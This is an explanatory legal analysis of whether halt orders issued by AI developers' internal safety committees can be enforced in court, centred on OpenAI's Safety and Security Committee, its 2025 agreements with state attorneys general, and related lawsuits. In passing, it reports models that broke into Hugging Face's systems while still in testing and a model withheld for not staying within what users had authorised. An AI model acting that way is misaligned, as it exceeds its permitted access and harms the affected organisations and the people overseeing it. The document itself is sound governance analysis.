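# Whether halt orders by AI developers' internal safety bodies can be made legally binding

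## What would make a halt order legally binding

Many companies that build advanced AI systems have an internal safety body, which is a committee, board or officer at the developer or its parent company that reviews safety. Some of these bodies can issue a halt order, which requires a release, deployment or training run to stop, wait or proceed only within limits. A halt order is legally binding when someone has a right to sue over it in a forum that can compel the company to comply or penalise it for refusing. A company can call an order final in its own policies without making it legally binding.

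Suppose that on a Friday a developer's safety committee orders a halt to the release of a new model, due on Monday. The chief executive disagrees and intends to release it anyway. The dispute is over whether anyone can hold the company to the committee's decision, and whether they can do so before Monday.

### Advice, delay and veto

A safety body can issue a binding halt order only if it has the power to halt a release, and many do not. An advisory body gives an opinion and management decides. A body with a power of delay can hold back a release for a fixed period or until management has run further tests. A body with a veto can block a release for as long as it withholds consent. If the committee in the example only advises, the chief executive who releases on Monday has not disobeyed an order, and a court would have nothing to enforce.

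The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at the US Department of Energy's nuclear sites, is an example of an intermediate arrangement. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the department must give the board access to its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but need not accept them. A committee with the same powers could require the chief executive to respond to a halt order, but not to comply with it.

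Published company policies often leave the extent of the power to halt unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. These are policies that set out which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Ten of the twelve earned at least half marks for describing how they decide whether to proceed or stop, but the paper found that most of the frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Under the OpenAI framework it assessed, a staff advisory group made recommendations, but leadership could decide without it, and the board of directors could reverse leadership's decision. Anthropic's policy at the time gave the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. At Naver, a South Korean company, the board or its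 risk committee had the final decision. Developers have since replaced some of these policies, and a company's practice may be stricter or looser than its published policy.

The wording of a halt order also affects whether it covers internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. An order that forbids a model's release does not necessarily forbid the company's own engineers to use it. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers set up an oversight board and a separate team for internal uses, and that these bodies enforce company policy through technical monitoring and human review. Both bodies would be made up of management's own staff, and their enforcement would last only as long as management supported it.

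### The four questions

If the committee has a veto on paper, the legal force of a halt order depends on whom it binds, who may enforce it, in which forum, and with what remedy.

A halt order may bind fewer people than the committee supposes. An executive who ignores it may breach a duty to the company, but the company may owe no duty to anyone outside it. A subsidiary that runs the release, or a cloud provider that already has a copy of the model, may owe no duty to the committee.

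A court can enforce a halt order only if someone with the right to sue brings a claim. A party to a contract can sue the other party for breach. Shareholders can sue over some wrongs, and regulators can sue over those that a legislature has assigned to them. A member of the public who fears that a model will cause harm usually has no claim before any harm occurs.

The committee could seek to enforce a halt order in a court, a regulator's own proceedings or a private tribunal. It could also appeal to the full board of directors, which may be the quickest option over a weekend. But the board can side with management, so the committee also needs a forum outside the company.

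The remedy is whatever the forum can order once it finds a breach. In the Friday case, whether the other three questions have any practical value depends on the remedy.

### Damages and court orders

The usual remedy for a broken contract in American and English law is damages, money that compensates the claimant for its loss. Damages would do little for the safety committee. A court would award them after a trial, perhaps years after the release. The committee's members also lose no money when the company releases the model, and most of the people whom the model might harm are not parties to any such contract. A company that expects large revenue from the release could treat the eventual payment as a cost of doing business.

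An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Anyone who disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine or even imprison them. Specific performance is an order to carry out a contract instead of paying for the breach. Where the company has promised not to release a model without consent, the two remedies have much the same effect, and either would address the committee's concern. Courts treat both as exceptional. A full trial would take far too long, so the claimant would need a temporary injunction over the weekend. Judges can grant one within hours, but they generally want to see a strong case and a harm that money could not repair later. Even in an urgent case, the claimant must already have a legal right to enforce.

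The Monday deadline matters most if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, because no court can recall the copies. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access can still restrict or withdraw that access later. The legal scholar Perez (2026) describes such a case in *The Law of Stop*. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone, and worldwide access did not return until 1 July. An order that arrives after Monday can therefore still have some effect on a hosted model, but Perez points out that stopping a model does not undo the messages it has sent, the payments it has made or the records it has changed.

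### Why the committee usually cannot sue

Normally, no one outside a company can sue to enforce an order the company gives itself. A contract needs at least two parties, and a committee of directors or employees has no legal existence separate from the company. If the chief executive overrides the committee, the legal claim belongs to the company, and its management and board decide whether to sue. Shareholders can sometimes sue in the company's name, but such suits face procedural hurdles and seldom produce a result within days.

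Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, similarly considered it "very difficult, if not impossible" to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. The company controls such a board's structure and membership, and senior management or the directors can disband it. A committee of the board of directors has more authority than a staff panel because directors outrank executives and can dismiss them. But that authority is internal to the company, and the full board can ordinarily overrule or dissolve a committee it created.

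The remaining option is pressure, and Schuett and colleagues list publicity, resignations, employee departures and shareholder activism as ways to apply it. Their examples suggest that this pressure can end the body itself. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first, and the board effectively stopped operating.

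### Charter, contract, statute and arbitration

Four legal routes can supply some of what the committee lacks.

A corporate charter, the founding document that a company files with the state, limits what directors and executives may do. It can create an approval right, which bars the company from taking a given step without the consent of whoever holds the right. If a separate shareholder held such a right over model releases, a release without that shareholder's consent would breach the charter, and the shareholder could ask a court to stop it. The right would offer little protection if management's allies had enough votes to remove it from the charter.

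A company can make halt orders legally enforceable through a contract, but a contract needs separate parties, so the safety body, or someone who will act on its decisions, has to be outside the company. Meta did something like this with its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a separate company, and that company engages the board's members. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues regarded it as the only ethics board with power to make binding decisions, though its decisions concern posts and not the release of AI models. A contract can also set penalties for disobedience, or let the company's directors override a decision by the same majority as the outside board. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept such a constraint. They also wrote that contractual liability is the worst legal consequence for a company that disobeys.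 That is too pessimistic in general, since a court may order a company to do what it promised (specific performance) in a suitable case, but it is a fair warning about a contract whose only remedy is money.

A statute binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and it usually names a public authority to enforce it. A legislature could require developers to obey their own safety committees, or penalise them for departing from their own published policies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, does the latter. Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

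In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to obey the decision of a private, independent tribunal. This decision, called an award, is stronger than an ordinary contractual promise because courts can refuse to enforce it only on a few grounds. Under the New York Convention of 1958, member states also enforce awards made abroad. Arbitration mostly provides a forum for disputes about a duty that comes from somewhere else, such as a contract. A company's own committee would struggle to qualify as an independent tribunal, and an agreement to arbitrate usually does not bind people who never signed it.

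### What existing AI rules require

Statute is the only one of these routes that does not depend on the company's consent. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. They include statutes, technical standards, international principles and developers' published policies. Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement to stop.

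He counted provisions fairly broadly. He included any that lets a public authority order an interruption, obliges a private party to carry one out, or requires developers to build in the capacity for one. The interruption could affect either the running of the system or the delivery of a service. An order to cease a violation counted if compliance might force the operator to withdraw the system. He left out measures against a single user, such as suspending an account, because the system keeps running for everyone else. He included enacted laws even if they had not yet taken effect.

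| Instrument | Who must or may stop what |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Providers must build a stop function into high-risk systems and must correct, withdraw, disable or recall those that break the rules. Deployers must suspend use when they have reason to consider that a system presents a risk. National authorities can order systems off the market, and the European Commission can require the same for general-purpose models. |
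| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using it. |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct violations or the case is serious. |
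| China, Measures on human-like interactive AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service when they discover a major security threat. Regulators can order a service to stop if the provider refuses corrections or the case is serious. |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. |
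| South Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force 2026) | After an investigation, the science minister can order an operator to cease or correct a breach of its safety duties. |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence (2025) | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. State agencies can require suspension or recall. |

The figure of seven in forty depends on what Perez chose to count. He counted thirteen American statutes on companion chatbots separately, none of which requires a stop. His own table treats them as one entry, which would make the figure seven in twenty-eight. He also excluded laws that govern older activities in which AI is now used, such as vehicle codes. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an export-control measure and came from none of the forty instruments. The survey therefore shows that little AI-specific law deals with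 stopping, but it does not measure what courts could do under company law, contract or other general powers.

California's provision is narrow, since it concerns failures of labelling, but it answers all four questions. It binds the customer who has lost the licence, and the state attorney general, a county counsel or a city attorney may sue in court for an injunction. Perez found no American AI-specific law that gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but it has not passed.

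The developers' own policies do not make halt orders legally binding. Perez lists policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and for each he enters "No one" under who holds authority to halt. He seems to mean binding authority, given the internal powers that Stelling and colleagues recorded at OpenAI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, recommends a board committee as one of four layers of control, but it is voluntary and contains no provision on halting a system.

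None of the seven binding instruments requires management to obey its own safety committee. A halt order might still have an indirect effect under the EU AI Act. A provider must act when it has "reason to consider" that a high-risk system breaks the rules. Perez criticises such triggers because the company decides for itself whether the condition is met, but the committee's written order would make it harder for management to claim it had no such reason. Even then, the duty would come from the Act, regulators would enforce it, and it would apply only if Monday's release counted as a high-risk system.

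## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release. This power rests on more than company policy, because since October 2025 OpenAI has had commitments about it to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee belongs to a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, while a separate for-profit company builds and sells the models. A company's own committee usually cannot sue the company, but the Foundation is a separate legal person and can sue the for-profit company if the two have a contract.

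### From recommendations to a power of delay

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024. According to OpenAI's announcement (2024), the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five of the company's technical and policy managers. Altman could therefore argue against a recommendation inside the committee, and the board could reject the committee's proposals.

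In September 2024, Sam Altman left the committee, and OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described it as an independent oversight committee of the board led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns, and OpenAI (2025) described the power similarly the following February. The committee was independent of management but not of the board, since all four members listed in Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* (Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman) were OpenAI directors.

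The board set out the committee's authority in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024, a resolution that directors sign instead of holding a meeting. OpenAI has not published it. At that stage the board could have withdrawn the authority by passing another resolution, and no outsider had a contract that required the board to keep it.

### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and later moved its commercial work into a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed transferring the business to a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must consider. The nonprofit would have lost control of the business and focused on philanthropy.

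The plan depended on two state attorneys general not objecting, because state attorneys general supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general oversees charitable assets in his state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. In May 2025, while both were still reviewing the plan, OpenAI revised it so that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. That October, about a year after Delaware's review began, both attorneys general agreed not to object to the plan, which OpenAI called a recapitalisation.

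The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out California's terms. Delaware issued its terms the next day in a Statement of No Objection, and those on the committee are much the same. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, described the result as concessions that ensured safety would be prioritised. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the original plan, counted twenty concessions and judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the December proposal. It also quoted Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

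### The committee's powers under the memorandum

Four clauses of the California Attorney General's memorandum deal directly with the committee.

Under **clause 8**, the charter of the public benefit corporation (PBC) must require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they deal with safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. Directors of a PBC normally balance its public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The rule also covers the board's response to the committee's decisions.

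In the Friday example, this would prevent the directors from overriding the halt order to avoid losing revenue from a delay. They could still override it if they honestly believed that Monday's release served the mission. Clause 8 limits the directors' reasons for acting but does not require them to obey the committee.

Clause 9 keeps the committee within the nonprofit and preserves the authority the board gave it in September 2024. It also requires the PBC and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. This contract could turn a halt order from an internal instruction into an obligation that the PBC owes the nonprofit, a separate legal entity.

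The approval right has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which could lead to a dispute over its scope. OpenAI had described the earlier power as the power to delay a release until it had resolved the safety concerns. The PBC could argue that the contract preserves only that power. The committee could answer that an indefinite delay amounts to a veto, because the release cannot go ahead until the committee is satisfied. The contract's wording would decide the point, but OpenAI has not published that either. The attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and any material amendments, but has no right to approve them.

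**Clause 10** requires the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's, though the other members can sit on both. It names Kolter as the first chair. The chair can observe all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives the information the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given on AI safety and security.

Under clause 11, the committee can demand "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release. It can do this even when the model's risks fall below the thresholds that developers' safety frameworks set for blocking a release. Without this clause, management could defend a release by showing that the model had passed the company's own tests.

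The clause is less clear about training and internal use. It mentions halting only a release, but the committee could argue that it may also stop a training run, because "mitigation measures" is a broader term and clause 9 extends its oversight to model development. The gap matters in practice because the models that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested at OpenAI.

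Clause 11 also requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but not to get his consent. If the nonprofit abolished the power to halt, he could cite the commitment that the committee "will continue to have" it, but if the nonprofit only narrowed the power, he might have to argue over whether that broke the memorandum.

### Who can enforce the memorandum

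The parties to the memorandum are the nonprofit and the attorney general. A lawyer for OpenAI signed on the nonprofit's behalf. Many clauses describe what the PBC will do, but the PBC is not a party, and under clause 23 the terms apply only to the parties. The attorney general would therefore find it hard to sue the PBC for breach. His contractual claim is against the nonprofit, which has to make the PBC behave as the memorandum describes.

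The enforcement clauses are otherwise fairly strong. Clause 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both parties accepted that court's jurisdiction in advance, so neither can delay a case by disputing where to litigate. The memorandum has no expiry date, and under clause 27 it ends only if both parties agree in writing. The nonprofit therefore cannot end it alone, though a future attorney general could agree to release the nonprofit.

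The memorandum sets no penalty for breach and does not provide for an injunction, specific performance or any other remedy, so a judge would have to apply the general law. The attorney general agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in reliance on OpenAI's statements, and clause 28 reserves all his rights. If those statements proved false, he could also argue that his promise no longer held. But a court would be reluctant to unwind a completed reorganisation, and the threat would be of little use over a single weekend.

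The negotiators drafted clauses 7 and 13 more precisely than clause 9. Clause 7 lists six steps that the PBC cannot take without the nonprofit's written approval, including changing its mission, selling material assets and creating new shares with the right to vote for directors. Releasing a model is not on the list, so the committee's approval right over releases depends on the contract in clause 9. Clause 13 covers the staff and services that the PBC must supply to the nonprofit free of charge, and it lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement between the two about what the nonprofit reasonably needs. Clause 9 has no such rule for disagreements over whether a release concerns "safety and security".

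### Whether Delaware law supports the approval right

OpenAI Group PBC is a Delaware company, so its contract with the nonprofit must comply with Delaware corporation law. Section 141(a) of that law puts a company's board in charge of its business and affairs, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Clause 8 of the memorandum uses the charter exception, citing section 141(a) and placing the mission-only duty in the PBC's charter. The approval right, however, is in a separate contract, and a contract that signs away a board's decisions may conflict with the general rule.

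A Delaware court found such a conflict in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*. Just before it sold shares to the public in 2014, the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed that it would not take eighteen kinds of action without the written consent of its founder, Ken Moelis. A pension fund that held shares in the bank sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company disputes, held that these consent requirements violated section 141(a), because they left the board unable to manage the company without the founder's permission. The court accepted that the bank could have achieved much the same result by putting the rights in its charter. (By coincidence, the same bank later advised Delaware's attorney general on OpenAI's recapitalisation.)

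The ruling alarmed companies and investors with similar agreements, and within months the Delaware legislature passed Section 122(18). The provision, in force since August 2024, allows a company to promise a current or prospective shareholder by contract that it will not take specified actions, or will not take them without the consent of a named person or body. A company that breaks the contract faces the ordinary remedies of contract law.

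In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the original ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. The court reasoned that the bank could lawfully have put the consent requirements in its charter, so they were at most voidable, meaning that they stood unless someone challenged them in time. It did not decide whether they violated section 141(a). An OpenAI shareholder who waited nine years to challenge the approval right could also lose for suing too late. The contract's main support, however, is section 122(18).

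Section 122(18) probably covers the contract, if its terms match the description in clause 9. The nonprofit is a shareholder in the PBC through its Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint directors. The statute allows a contract to require the consent of "persons or bodies" other than the shareholder, and a committee of the shareholder's board seems to qualify. An obligation to obtain approval before a release is also the kind of restriction the section describes.

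The PBC must also receive something in return for its promise, but the statute lets its board set the minimum, and the nonprofit's cooperation in the recapitalisation might be enough. The contract cannot contradict the PBC's charter or contain anything that Delaware law would forbid in a charter. A conflict with the PBC's charter is unlikely because of the mission-only duty. Delaware law would probably allow a veto over releases in a charter, since companies can give a class of shares the right to veto specified actions.

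Two doubts remain even if the contract satisfies all these conditions. First, section 122(18) makes a consent right lawful but does not widen it, so if the contract gives the committee only a right to ask for delays, the statute does not give it a veto. Second, directors still owe their company fiduciary duties of loyalty and care when they decide whether to perform or break such a contract. Directors of an ordinary company might argue that loyalty to shareholders required them to break it and pay damages. Clause 8 prevents the PBC's directors from making that argument on safety questions, though they could still claim that the breach served the mission.

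### The Friday example at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI's committee issues the halt order in the Friday example and the PBC's chief executive defies it. Three kinds of claimant might try to stop him.

| Claimant and defendant | Source of the duty | Forum | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit against the PBC | The contract required by clause 9 | The forum named in the contract, or probably the Delaware Court of Chancery | Injunction or specific performance |
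| California's attorney general against the nonprofit | The memorandum and charity law | San Francisco Superior Court | An order that the nonprofit use its powers over the PBC |
| A member of the public against either | None that arises from the halt order | None | None |

The most direct claim is the nonprofit's against the PBC. The nonprofit would ask a judge for a temporary injunction, arguing that the PBC was about to break its contract. It could argue that money would not repair the harm, because its mission is to protect the public and no sum paid to a charity would do that. The PBC might reply that the nonprofit owns a large part of the company and would profit from the release. If the contract includes an admission that a breach would cause irreparable harm, Delaware judges would usually give it weight. The contract would also need to cover whichever company carries out the release,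 since the PBC may act through a subsidiary that did not sign it.

Starting the claim may be harder than winning it. The committee cannot sue in its own name, so someone with authority to act for the nonprofit would have to instruct lawyers. Unless the unpublished resolution of September 2024 gives the committee that authority, the decision to sue falls to the nonprofit's full board, most of whose members are also directors of the PBC.

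The nonprofit could also avoid court by replacing the PBC's directors, whom it appoints and can remove under clause 2. The new directors could then order the chief executive to stop. Not For Private Gain points out that other shareholders can also remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit needs only a vote of its own board, so it could act much faster, even over a weekend. But its board would mostly be voting to remove its own members from the PBC's board.

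If the PBC ignored a halt order and the nonprofit did nothing, California's attorney general could sue the nonprofit in San Francisco. He would argue that the committee no longer had the authority described in clause 11 if the PBC could ignore its orders without consequence. He could also rely on charity law, under which the nonprofit's directors owe duties to its mission. Not For Private Gain expects that the attorneys general could also step in if the committee itself failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. That power would be wider than the nonprofit's claim against the PBC, because it would not depend on a halt order.

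The attorney general would first have to learn of the dispute. OpenAI must tell him about changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell him that the committee has issued a halt order or that the PBC has disobeyed one. Senior PBC staff meet with his office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee do so twice a year. Unless someone warned him over the weekend, he would probably learn of the release afterward. Even if he won in court, the order would bind the nonprofit, which would then have to act against the PBC.

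The California Attorney General can sue OpenAI's public benefit corporation directly under other laws, as he did in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face incident.

A member of the public who feared harm from the model would have no legal claim based on the halt order. Only its two parties could enforce the memorandum, and only the nonprofit and the PBC could enforce the contract. The nonprofit exists to benefit humanity, but charity law generally leaves enforcement of its purposes to the attorney general, because charities would face too many lawsuits if any beneficiary could sue. The public therefore depends on two state attorneys general, who may have other priorities.

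### How the committee has used its power

In its first year, the committee disclosed almost nothing about its decisions. O'Brien (2025) interviewed Kolter for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* days after the recapitalisation. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed the powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases" until OpenAI had put mitigations in place. He would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

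Kolter answered the question under oath in May 2026, while testifying at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed a model. Kolter said there had been no pushback.

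The testimony shows that the committee does more than rubber-stamp releases, but not that its orders are legally binding. Kolter spoke of requests, and management's acceptance of them does not show what would happen if it refused. He also gave no dates in the quoted passage, so both delays may have come before the approval right existed. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with clause 11 based on this evidence, but only "presumed compliant" with clause 9, because OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract.

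More recently, in late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, but the committee's part in that decision is unknown. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised. Jain works for management, and the report does not mention the committee, which may have demanded the decision, approved it, or learned of it afterwards. If management made the decision alone, it shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model voluntarily, but not what happens when management and the committee disagree.

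### Overlapping boards, staff and scope

Critics of the arrangement have focused on the people who would have to use these powers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which assessed the company a year after the agreements, found that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sat on the PBC's board. If the chief executive defied a halt order with the PBC board's support, those nine directors could decide whether the nonprofit should sue.

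OpenAI has a reasonable legal answer. On safety and security, directors must pursue the same mission on both boards, so in theory they have no divided loyalty. Clause 21 also requires those who hold both positions to take annual training on their duties. But a director who had voted for the release on the PBC's board would have to conclude, perhaps the same day, that the release was a breach worth taking to court. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could consistently keep the two roles apart.

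The nonprofit also has financial reasons to prefer speed. In the recapitalisation it received about 26 per cent of the PBC's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more if the shares rise at least tenfold in value within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. Clause 8 forbids the PBC's directors from considering the profits of shareholders, including the nonprofit, but it would be hard to prove in court what a director had considered.

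The agreements required the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation to appoint, within a year, at least one more director who would not sit on the PBC's board. In July 2026 it appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. On 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline, the foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the PBC's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

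Christiano strengthens the committee's expertise and its independence from the PBC. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests, and advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of that risk was 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He added that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that other members of the committee took the issues seriously.

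A member with these views is more likely to support a halt order. The appointment has less effect on whether anyone would enforce one, because the nonprofit's nine other directors can still outvote its two separate directors. The committee had four members in November 2025, three of whom sat on both boards. If its membership has otherwise stayed the same, those three still outnumber Kolter and Christiano.

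The committee's access to staff is another weak point. Its members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. The group also cited testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation. But the OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

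Under clause 13, the nonprofit can ask the PBC for the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final word if the PBC objects. If the committee appears to lack staff, the most likely explanations are that the nonprofit has not asked for them or has not disclosed them. Staff could matter a good deal just before a release, when the committee would need its own evidence about the model to persuade a judge.

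The committee also depends on OpenAI's employees to tell it about problems. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the committee and two other oversight bodies. They said their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. The three are in dispute with the company, but if their account is right, the committee may hear about a dangerous release too late to stop it.

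The third complaint concerns the meaning of "safety and security". The mission-only duty and the approval right apply only to safety and security matters, and OpenAI has not published a definition of the phrase. Kolter interpreted it broadly when he spoke to O'Brien, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, the theft of model weights and the effects of chatbots on mental health. His interpretation would not bind the PBC in court. If the chief executive described Monday's release as an ordinary commercial decision, the nonprofit would have to prove otherwise before it could enforce the approval right. A contract can avoid this problem by letting the committee decide the scope of its own authority, and OpenAI may have included such a term. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to publish the relevant language, along with the board's resolution of September 2024.

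OpenAI could do so in its first annual report on its mission. Clause 17 requires the PBC to publish one at least once a year, which on a natural reading made the first due by late October 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, it had not appeared by early September, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it since. The report must demonstrate progress towards the mission, but the clause does not require it to cover halt orders, delays or the terms of the approval right.

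## The Musk and California lawsuits against OpenAI

If OpenAI's safety committee fails to act, or the nonprofit does nothing when the PBC ignores the committee, someone else would have to go to court. Two lawsuits show who that could be, though neither is about a halt order that management disobeyed. In *Musk v. Altman*, a donor tried to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose and lost because he had sued too late. In *People v. OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC*, filed on 16 November 2026, California's attorney general is suing the nonprofit and the PBC under general consumer-protection and nuisance law.

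### Musk's claim

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He now runs a competitor, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in a federal court in California. Fortune (2026) reported just before the trial that he had narrowed the case from 26 claims to two. These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping benefits one has no right to. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, faced a related claim of helping with the breach.

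A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Musk said he had funded a nonprofit to develop AI safely and openly for the public, and that the defendants had turned it into a business that enriched them. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had placed no restrictions on his donations. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, Musk's former chief of staff testified that he had not heard of any restrictions.

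Musk sought remedies that would have given the court something close to a power to halt releases. In April 2026, *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Musk, 2026) requested a permanent injunction holding both the nonprofit and the for-profit company to "safety-first AI development". The court would have had continuing supervision over any future product release that touched on this commitment, and could have held OpenAI in contempt for breaching it.

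Such an injunction would have been hard to enforce. Federal judges must describe in reasonable detail what an injunction forbids, and a company cannot tell from the words "safety-first" whether it may release a particular model. An injunction requiring the PBC to obey its committee's halt orders would have been more precise, because a halt order names the model, but Musk did not ask for such an injunction.

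### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

California once let only its attorney general enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI (2025) asked the court to end the case before trial, arguing that Musk had no standing, or right to sue, and that no charitable trust existed for him to enforce.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the request after a hearing in January 2026. Her ruling, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, relies on a line of California cases that began in 1964 with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. In *Holt*, the state's supreme court let trustees of a medical college sue their fellow trustees. It held that anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust could enforce it, partly because the attorney general could not practically handle all enforcement alone.

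A donor can also have a special interest. In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue over the university's alleged breach of the conditions on a professorship the donor had endowed. The judge in Musk's case also cited the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, which lists the person who created a trust among those who can enforce it. OpenAI objected that much of Musk's money had passed through intermediaries, but this did not win it a ruling before trial either.

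The decision helps donors more than a safety committee. A donor who sued over a defied halt order would have to prove that the gift created a trust and that the trust's purpose included the kind of safety the order protected. Few people could prove this, since OpenAI now raises most of its money from investors, who buy a financial interest and do not create a trust. The ruling also comes from a federal trial judge interpreting state law, so California courts are free to disagree.

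A director of the nonprofit may have a better claim than a donor. The judge noted that Musk had not been directly affiliated with OpenAI for years, so his standing had to come from an interest in its assets. The statute she cited, section 5142 of the California Corporations Code, also lets a charity's directors and officers sue over a breach of its charitable trust, so Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, or his colleague Paul Christiano might be able to sue without first getting the approval of the nonprofit's board.

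Such a lawsuit would be harder to win than a claim under the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC. The director would have to prove a breach of the charity's purpose, whereas the nonprofit would only have to prove that the PBC had broken its promise. OpenAI could also object that section 5142 governs Californian corporations and that its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware.

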